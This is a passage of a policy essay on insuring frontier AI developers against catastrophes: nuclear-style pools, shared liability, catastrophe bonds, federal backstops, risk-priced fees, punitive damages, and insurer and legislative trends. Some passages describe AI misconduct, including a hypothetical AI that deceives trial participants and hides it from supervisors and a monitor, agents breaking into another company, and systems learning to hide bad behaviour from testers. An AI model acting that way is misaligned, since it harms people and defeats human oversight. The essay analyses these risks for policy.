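A $5 billion policy for the developer in the scenario table would cover the full cost if AI agents damaged several companies' systems or a cyberattack stopped payments across a region. It would cover only 5 percent of the cost of the grid attack and 0.05 percent of the cost of the pandemic. It would cover about $4.6 million of the $8.5 million in expected yearly harm, or 54 percent, and a larger policy would raise that share only slowly.

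| Money available for one accident | Share of expected harm covered |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 54% |
| $16.3 billion | 57% |
| $100 billion | 77% |
| $1 trillion | 79% |
| $10 trillion | 100% |

The second row is the most the American nuclear industry would have to pay for an accident at one reactor. A developer with $200 billion could in principle pay for the grid attack, but no company could pay for the pandemic. Weil thinks the real gap is wider than in this invented case, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

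There are several ways to pay for losses above the policy limit. Some only provide money for victims, while others also give developers a reason to prevent the disaster.

### Layers of nuclear insurance

The Price-Anderson Act provides compensation for victims of American nuclear accidents in layers. The first layer is $500 million of private insurance, bought by the owner of each plant site. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for this coverage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That premium is 0.3 percent of the coverage limit, compared with the 6 to 10 percent Trout expected for AI catastrophes.

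If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the next layer of costs. They owe up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. The industry owes nothing beyond the $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

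No American accident has reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation at once at Fukushima. A similar American accident would have a limit of $47.8 billion, about half of Fukushima's cost, because the second layer would apply to each reactor.

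The arrangement is better at compensating victims than at rewarding care. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which should speed up payment. But every owner, including the owner of the damaged reactor, pays the same amount per reactor into the second layer, so making a reactor safer doesn't reduce what its owner would owe. The owner of the damaged reactor does also lose its plant.

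An AI version of the nuclear pool would have perhaps five contributors instead of 95 reactors, so each would have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion. Anthropic could probably pay that, but a start-up couldn't. Critics call the limit on nuclear liability a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. A limit on AI liability would have the same effect.

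### Making other developers pay

The other developers could instead pay whatever the responsible one can't. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) bases this idea on the state funds that make insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. Unlike members of a mutual, the developers would contribute no fixed sum in advance, and their obligation would grow with the damage.

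The invented developer from the discussion of judgment-proof companies shows how the incentive would work. It has $10 billion in assets and no insurance. A $300 million precaution would cut its yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the accident happened, the other developers would owe $90 billion, so the precaution would save them an expected $900 million a year, three times its cost. The developer itself would still save only $100 million, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution unless the others persuaded it or contributed.

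They would have to cooperate to do that. If four developers shared the excess equally, each would save $225 million, and none would pay $300 million alone. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, and perhaps form a mutual to cover their new risk. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law to protect such agreements. But unlike an insurer, a developer could not refuse to cover a reckless company. It would remain exposed to a reckless rival even if it were not allowed to inspect that rival, so the law would probably need to give developers a right of inspection.

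Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, estimated from measures such as training compute, parameter count and AI revenue. These reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is. A company that greatly improved its containment would still owe the same share unless the formula also included test results.

Friedman's default rule would make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the other developers pay. This limits moral hazard, but it would also bankrupt a company that might be needed to repair the damage, or let less careful rivals buy its technology. He therefore considers having the others start paying sooner, with their payments treated as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

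The industry's combined wealth would also fall short. Even if six developers could each pay $300 billion, they would cover only 18 percent of the pandemic's $10 trillion in harm. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law article, Weil estimated that sharing liability among several parties would raise the largest harm they could pay for less than tenfold.

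### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would set money aside before an accident. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they would get all their money back when the bond ended.

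The contract has to define the event that releases the money, known as the trigger. Each option has a drawback.

| Trigger | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A judge orders the developer to pay | Victims may wait years |
| Measured event | An AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources | The event may not match the actual harm |
| Industry losses | AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | One developer's carelessness costs all of them |

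AI Frontiers suggests that a measured event could move the money into escrow, where it would stay until a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand several times that amount as compensation for the uncertainty:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

A $500 million bond would then cost $50 million to $70 million a year. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even the top of that later range would only match the $5 billion policy this section began with.

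An expected loss of 2 percent is also high for a bond that pays out only after a catastrophe. It implies that investors would lose everything about once in 50 years. In the scenario table, only the grid attack or the pandemic would trigger a bond covering losses between $5 billion and $10 billion, and the chance of either happening is about 1 in 50,000 each year. The proposal's 2 percent is 1,000 times higher. Neither figure is based on data, so investors might disagree about the price by a very large factor.

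The coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety. If the safest developer paid 10 percent and the least safe paid 14 percent, the difference on a $500 million bond would be $20 million a year. The people who compiled the index would have the same problems measuring safety as an insurer. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy a developer's bonds, it would be a sign of greater danger than regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

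Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on both the bonds and their shares unless they had also bet against technology companies. Even so, the collateral behind the bonds would be safer than a rival developer's promise to pay, which might be worth least just after a catastrophe.

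### The government as a backstop

A government backstop is a promise to share losses above a certain level. The terrorism program that surveys insurers is an example. When Congress created it in 2002, it also required insurers to offer the coverage they had begun to exclude. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the current terms:

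- The government pays nothing unless insured losses reach $200 million in a year.
- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance in the program.
- The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that deductible.
- Neither the insurers nor the government pay for losses above $100 billion in a year.

An insurer with $10 billion in premiums would have a $2 billion deductible. If it lost $12 billion, the government would pay $8 billion and the insurer $4 billion.

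The Treasury recovers some of this money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism coverage. If insurers' own payments fall below a set total ($58.7 billion in 2026), the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the amount subject to recovery. For AI, a surcharge on developers alone would be fairer and would give them more reason to prevent a disaster.

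The deductible would also work badly for a specialised insurer. Suppose a mutual insured only frontier developers and collected $1 billion a year in premiums. Its deductible would be $200 million. After a $20 billion accident, the government would pay about $15.8 billion and the mutual about $4.2 billion. The mutual would have much less reason to prevent the accident than if it had to pay all $20 billion, although it might not offer that much coverage without government help.

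The existing program could cover an AI-assisted attack by terrorists, but it wouldn't cover most other AI disasters. For the program to apply, the Treasury has to find that one or more people acted to coerce the public or influence the government. Harm caused by AI agents that escaped from a laboratory wouldn't qualify, and neither would an attack by a criminal who only wanted money. In a public comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) complained of a similar gap for ordinary cyberattacks, which it wants a separate federal reinsurance program to cover.

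Temporary backstops tend to last. Congress first authorised the terrorism insurance program for three years and has renewed it repeatedly. By September 2026, the House and Senate had passed extensions with different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House accepted the Senate's version on December 8 and sent it to the president (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). The bill would keep the program running until 2034.

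*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance for the rarest disasters. Unlike the nuclear industry's second layer, this pool would pay for recurring losses, which ordinary insurers can already handle fairly well. The government would therefore have to cover catastrophes whose cost the other developers could have shared.

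### Charging for the risk in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government collect a fee before each large training run, with the amount depending on the danger. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters beyond what private insurers can pay for. Trout objects that the old fees for government nuclear coverage depended only on a plant's power output, so they gave an owner no reason to run the plant more carefully.

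Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. The basic calculation is

fee = probability of the disaster × harm it would do

Under Trout's method, the fee for the pandemic in the scenario table would be $2 million a year. An insurer with a $5 billion limit would expect to pay only $1,000 a year for the same risk. The method would therefore charge for harm that no insurer would pay for.

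To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a higher payment if it is more common than the group predicted. In Prelec's method, the score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose the group predicts that 20 percent of experts will put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, but 30 percent do. Each expert who gave that answer scores about 0.41. If the group predicts that 25 percent will answer 1 in 10,000 but only 10 percent do, each of those experts scores about −0.92. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. If most other experts are honest, an expert's honest answer is therefore the one whose popularity the group is most likely to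 have underestimated.

Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, because that would reduce their fees. Under Trout's proposal, most respondents would be independent experts, and a developer's own estimates could be left out when setting its fee. The proposal also includes fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

The scoring rewards honest answers, but if most experts shared the same mistake, the fee would still be wrong. Experts' opinions about AI also vary enormously. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, but one in ten put it at 25 percent or more. If the experts surveyed to set the fee put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 percent, the fee would be $100 billion. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the fee would amount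 to a ban.

The survey might also fail to reward a careful developer. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. Two developers using the same amount would get the same estimate, even if one had much better safeguards, unless the survey covered each developer separately.

Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several supporters. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, its total budget is

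(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, making a research budget of $16 million. It would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. This would help fund research that all developers need but none wants to pay for alone. But fees spent on research couldn't be used to compensate victims, so taxpayers would have to pay them after a disaster.

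### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for extreme risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

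The system might have done far more damage if it had hidden its behaviour until it had a chance to pursue a larger goal. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim. The developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked while it still had the money and a court could still collect it.

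The example charges the developer for only part of the risk if such accidents are uncommon. Suppose the developer had thought before deployment that the trial accident was 10 percent likely. It would then have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the $2 billion risk it was creating. If no other accident could lead to such damages, the court would have to award $20 billion to charge for the whole risk. An award that large could bankrupt many developers, which is the problem the damages were supposed to avoid.

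The sums in the scenario table are more manageable. Harm above the $5 billion policy limit accounts for $3.9 million of the $8.5 million expected yearly loss. The $200 million agent accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, so if courts added $390 million in punitive damages to every such accident, the developer's expected yearly liability would rise by the same $3.9 million. An insurer that covered those damages would then have a reason to consider the whole expected loss. Some American states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay them itself there.

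American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, which is hard to prove for most AI accidents. Courts are also reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm, and the $2 billion award is 200 times the victims' losses. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that no court has based punitive damages on harm that might have happened but didn't. Judges could treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous without changing the law for other industries, but they couldn't limit a new rule on punitive damages to AI. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

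Trout doubts that the damages would make developers much safer even if they were legal. Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, so developers would learn little from the threat of an award about which dangers to reduce, and might decide to invest in good lawyers rather than safety. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophic risk requires estimating that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. That is true, but a small disagreement about the probability could still change the award enormously. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.002 percent instead of 0.2 percent would award $20 million instead of $2 billion.

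### Do the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm?

Weil names two situations in which his approach would fail. In the first, smaller accidents are unlikely to precede the catastrophe, so developers don't expect to pay for near misses. In the second, the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent the catastrophe. He sees no strong reason to think that either is likely.

The table below compares four precautions.

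| Precaution | Effect on harm an insurer could pay for | Effect on larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents during tests | Fewer break-ins at other companies | A system is less likely to escape human control |
| Blocking requests for help with fraud | Fewer claims from fraud victims | Little change |
| Blocking help with dangerous viruses | Little change | A pandemic is less likely |
| Training away bad behaviour that testers notice | Fewer visible accidents | The system may learn to hide the behaviour |

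Weil's claim is most plausible for failures of isolation. The same weakness may let an agent break into another company during a test or escape human control altogether, and the Hugging Face breach was a warning of this kind. Slowing a risky deployment would also reduce both kinds of harm.

His claim is much weaker for biological weapons. Preventing a pandemic would save an insurer very little, because its policy would pay only a tiny part of the cost. Punitive damages might not correct this, because they require a victim who can sue. If police stopped a criminal before he released a virus, there would probably be no such victim.

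The last row of the table is more troubling, because a precaution against small accidents could remove the warnings without reducing the danger. In the clinical trial, investigators discovered the deception because people were hurt. A developer facing a $2 billion award for such an accident would have a strong reason to prevent another, and the cheapest way might be to train the system until it stopped misbehaving in ways anyone noticed.

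Weil recognises this problem in his replies to comments on the summary of his article. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the actual harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This would avoid large awards for accidents that had little to do with catastrophe. But courts would have to estimate how much each precaution reduced the risk of a disaster that had never happened. And if no affordable precaution reduced both kinds of harm, courts would award no punitive damages to make the developer address the larger one.

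### Harm that nobody could pay for

Every scheme that pays after a disaster needs someone to claim the money and someone to enforce the claim. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to do either. A catastrophe that left survivors but destroyed the courts and banks would have much the same effect. An insurer would expect to pay nothing in these cases, so it would have no financial reason to include them in the premium, however likely they were. Rival developers and bond investors wouldn't have to pay either. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks.

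The financial incentive that liability creates fails at harms well short of extinction. In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would lose no more money if the system killed a billion. Its executives would still have strong non-financial reasons to prevent the additional deaths, but no scheme that pays after the event would add a financial one.

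Fees collected in advance and damages for near misses avoid this problem because the developer pays while the legal system still works, but someone has to decide what to charge. At the $3 million per death the FAA uses for rocket launches, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $24,000 trillion. A developer with a one in a million yearly chance of causing them would owe $24 billion a year, about a third of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If the chance were 1 percent, it would owe $240 trillion a year, more than the world produces in that time.

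No developer could pay the second amount, so a correct price would stop it from operating. Whether it could continue would depend almost entirely on the estimated probability, and private insurers have no money at stake in getting that estimate right. Required insurance therefore can't be the only protection against extinction. Weil accepts this in a July 2026 essay that leaves extreme catastrophes to public oversight. Officials would have to assess those risks before a model harmed anyone, even if insurers handled all the others.

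## Are insurers and legislatures moving toward this?

For the most part, they are not. Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the new policies they sell for AI are small. Legislatures are asking frontier developers for reports and outside reviews, not for proof of insurance.

### The retreat from ordinary policies

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI because insurers wrote them before generative AI became common. They are usually assumed to cover harm from AI as they would harm from any other tool, which insurers call silent coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate by AIUC and its co-authors that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent coverage that nobody has priced.

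Insurers are trying to limit their coverage of AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, as Tech Policy Press noted. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, made three AI exclusions available. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests, CSIS reports. In July, the office's parent company, Verisk, confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

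An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not use that permission. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. CSIS forecasts that exclusions could become normal when businesses next renew their policies.

Some of the wording is very broad. W. R. Berkley's version bars coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer sued a shop over an injury and mentioned in passing that the shop used AI to schedule its staff, the insurer could try to refuse the whole claim. Other insurers cover AI but cap payouts for it at a small fraction of the policy's total limit.

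A chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with 8 common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 where coverage is available, 9 where it is limited and 90 where it is excluded. This count overstates the gap, because one policy is often enough to cover a risk. Employment insurance can cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, for instance, even though a cyber policy won't. Product liability and general liability policies still cover injuries and property damage from faulty AI, which are among the harms that matter most for required insurance.

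Insurers worry most about accumulation. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. They are also reacting to lawsuits. The cumulative number of American suits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance.

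The retreat may be temporary. Insurers excluded hacking and data losses from general policies before a separate cyber insurance market developed over about 20 years. Kenneth Abraham doubts that insurers usually make their customers safer, but he and the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because insurers are already paying some claims under existing policies.

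The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they don't show that insurers would refuse to cover a frontier developer. However, an insurer that covered both a developer and its customers would also worry about accumulation.

### How does AI do on insurers' own test?

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern the losses: whether they happen at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. The other four are whether customers can afford the premium, whether the policy limit is high enough to be useful, whether the coverage is consistent with public policy, and whether it is legal.

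*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Geneva Association, 2025) applies this checklist to generative AI. According to the association's summary, generative AI did worst on three criteria: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the customer's superior knowledge. CSIS reports that AI failed these three outright, had some difficulty with five others and passed one. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion, so CSIS's statement that AI "does not yet pass" is firmer than the assessment behind it.

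The assessment covers business use of generative AI in general, and the three failures look different for a frontier developer. The failure on maximum loss is worse, since the harm could reach trillions of dollars, far beyond any policy limit.

The average loss is hard to estimate in both cases. CSIS lists losses and claims from AI systems ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer could learn little about the next loss by averaging such different events.

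For a frontier developer, the insurer's lack of knowledge is the easiest of the three problems to fix. An insurer of ordinary businesses may not know which of its customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, respondents relied mostly on opinion because underwriters collected little data on AI use. A frontier developer's insurer would have one customer to examine and could refuse to sell a policy until it had tested the developer's models.

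Insurers often lack that access. Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to approved organisations because of the models' hacking abilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, together with public tests that are now too easy for the best models, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Required insurance would give developers a strong reason to give insurers access.

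CSIS considers this lack of knowledge the most fundamental problem and expects every other failure to become easier to fix once insurers can verify how companies manage AI. That is plausible for chatbot errors but less so for catastrophes, because an insurer that knew the exact chance of a $10 trillion pandemic still couldn't pay the claims.

### What can companies buy?

A few insurers do sell policies written for AI. CSIS describes these products:

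| Seller | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulations |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large businesses over their use of generative AI |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, use of material without permission, and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
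| PICC (China) | Claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation |

Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, the highest limit in the specialist market, according to CSIS. AXA XL's coverage is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that relies on ChatGPT isn't eligible. The Geneva Association says insurers may exclude harmful uses such as deepfakes and intentional defamation.

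These policies mostly deal with errors, copyright and regulation, the everyday problems of selling or using AI. They give insurers some practice at testing AI systems, and AIUC already makes coverage depend on passing its tests. But an insurer could cover chatbot errors for years and learn little about whether a model will help someone attack a power grid.

Ordinary cyber policies may not cover damage by a rogue AI agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from roughly 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer might not pay. A law requiring coverage would have to settle such definitions in advance.

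### How much insurance do frontier developers have?

OpenAI has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. Kalinich said at the time that the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. OpenAI's coverage is small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims it faces.

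Anthropic's stock market filing warns that insurers may lack expertise as well as capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list unlikely disasters in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about what insurers would sell. The copyright settlement is better evidence of a gap in coverage, since Anthropic agreed to pay it with its own money. Sellers reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, however large.

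Both companies have reportedly considered captives, and CSIS says Anthropic has also considered using investors' money for future settlements. CSIS points out that a captive adds nothing to the insurance market. If the leading developers all use captives, outside insurers will gain no experience covering them, and a later law that barred captives would have to create a market almost from nothing.

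Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that pays OpenAI $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could therefore recover at most $100,000. Other developers offer similar terms. Several developers make an exception by protecting customers against intellectual property claims. These terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so a developer's required insurance would mainly matter to those people.

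The table compares existing coverage with the main proposals.

| Coverage or proposal | Amount for one company |
|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy that CSIS describes | $50 million |
| The broad mandate that Trout rejects | About $100 million |
| OpenAI's reported coverage | Up to $300 million |
| Most that Trout thinks insurers would now risk on an AI catastrophe | About $500 million |
| Trout's narrow mandate | At least $2 billion |
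| McCluskey's proposal | Roughly $10 billion to $100 billion |

OpenAI's reported coverage is at most 15 percent of Trout's minimum, and it may exclude some of the catastrophes that his mandate would require insurers to cover. The largest specialist policy covers 2.5 percent of that minimum. Weil's latest version has no figure to compare.

A legislature could start by requiring an amount of coverage that developers can already buy, perhaps $300 million, and raise it as insurers learned more. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the company. If the law listed the harms a policy must cover, legislators would soon find out which ones insurers refuse to cover.

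### Have legislatures required it?

CSIS reviews AI laws and proposals in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China, and describes none that requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance or prove they could pay for a disaster. The review is selective, so a less prominent bill might include such a requirement. But the measures that have advanced furthest in the United States rely on incident reports, audits and private verification.

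As passed, California's SB 1047, the best-known early attempt to regulate frontier developers, would have required safety plans and outside audits and allowed the state to sue developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed what its supporters see as the strictest state AI safeguards yet. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that outside organisations would review the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. The state couldn't use the findings to stop development. Anthropic supported the proposal, while OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. In August the proposal still needed the approval of the House and the governor.

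Ryan doesn't describe an insurance requirement in the proposal, but its reviews would work well with one. They would apply to disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. Even the minimum property damage would be more than three times OpenAI's reported coverage. An insurer could also use the published findings to set a premium, without relying on the developer's account of its safety.

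The European Union once seemed closer to requiring insurance. The European Parliament called for it in 2020, but the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 left the need for insurance to a later review. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, so the review will not happen. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software and AI, which gives victims another way to claim compensation but doesn't ensure that a developer can pay. Britain makes manufacturers strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode, but CSIS found that it treats almost no other AI this way.

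China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that call for specialised insurance for AI and other priority technologies, supported by a national system of risk reserves. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry. As CSIS describes them, the guidelines encourage insurers to sell more coverage but do not require developers to buy it in order to operate.

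The most prominent supporter of a mandate whom CSIS mentions is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, as nuclear operators do. CSIS objects that America has roughly a hundred reactors in known places, while AI is part of millions of business processes and one fault could cause losses everywhere. This is a good argument against copying nuclear insurance for every business that uses AI, but a weaker one against a mandate for frontier developers, who are fewer than reactor owners and just as easy to identify. It would be harder to show that thousands of scattered losses all came from the same model.

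### What does CSIS want governments to do?

CSIS worries that businesses will avoid AI they can't insure. It makes four recommendations to help insurers return to the market, but compulsory insurance isn't one of them.

The first proposal is a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, but the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database would be modelled on an aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976, which gives people who report near misses some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year. Anonymity would also remove a developer's fear that reporting a near miss would raise its premium. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of AI insurance, also want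 regulators to collect standardised incident data.

The second is a working group of state and federal officials that would judge how broad AI exclusions should be. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. CSIS argues that businesses need this clarity because silent coverage can fail when they claim on it. In February 2026, for example, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

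The third is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, with layers like those of nuclear insurance. CSIS cites a design from AIUC and its co-authors in which private coverage would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. The first layer is larger than OpenAI's reported coverage, so even this design depends on the market growing. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better loss data before using it. Moral hazard from the promised coverage could impose costs even in years without a disaster, contrary to CSIS's claim that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out.

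The last proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for CSIS's research. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers. CSIS responds by pointing to public licensing and to state bills that would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being strict. CSIS adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at stake. That answers part of Weil's objection if the developer has substantial outside insurance, which CSIS's plan would not require.

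## Is it better than yes-or-no approval?

Under approval licensing, a company may not train or release a model until a public authority agrees. Governments regulate new drugs this way. The manufacturer runs trials, and nobody may sell the drug until officials have studied the results and approved it. An AI developer would submit its safety evaluations, and officials could keep a model off the market if it had dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

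The main argument for approval is that some harm can't be undone. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) calls for tests and other controls before release, because by the time a court works out what went wrong in an AI catastrophe, it may be too late to repair the harm. Approval also doesn't depend on the developer's wealth or on victims being able to sue. Officials can refuse a model that might start a pandemic, even though no insurer could pay for the damage.

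Ball (2025) worries in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a single regulator would become a chokepoint. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and each group could lobby the agency to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to safety. AI companies would lobby too, and officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them. Ball adds that Congress often gives an agency a job without the money to do it. His example is the office that enforces AI chip export limits, which has outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support.

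Weil argues that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a good argument for preferring courts to regulators, but it doesn't support relying on insurers, who also have to decide before anything has gone wrong.

### The 2026 proposals to block models

Most recent proposals in Congress would let the government block models. If officials did nothing, a developer could release its model, whereas under approval licensing the developer would have to wait for permission.

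In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill of the second kind. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that developers would have a duty to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block certain unsafe models, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court. Days later, Rozen added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety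 talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court before blocking a model.

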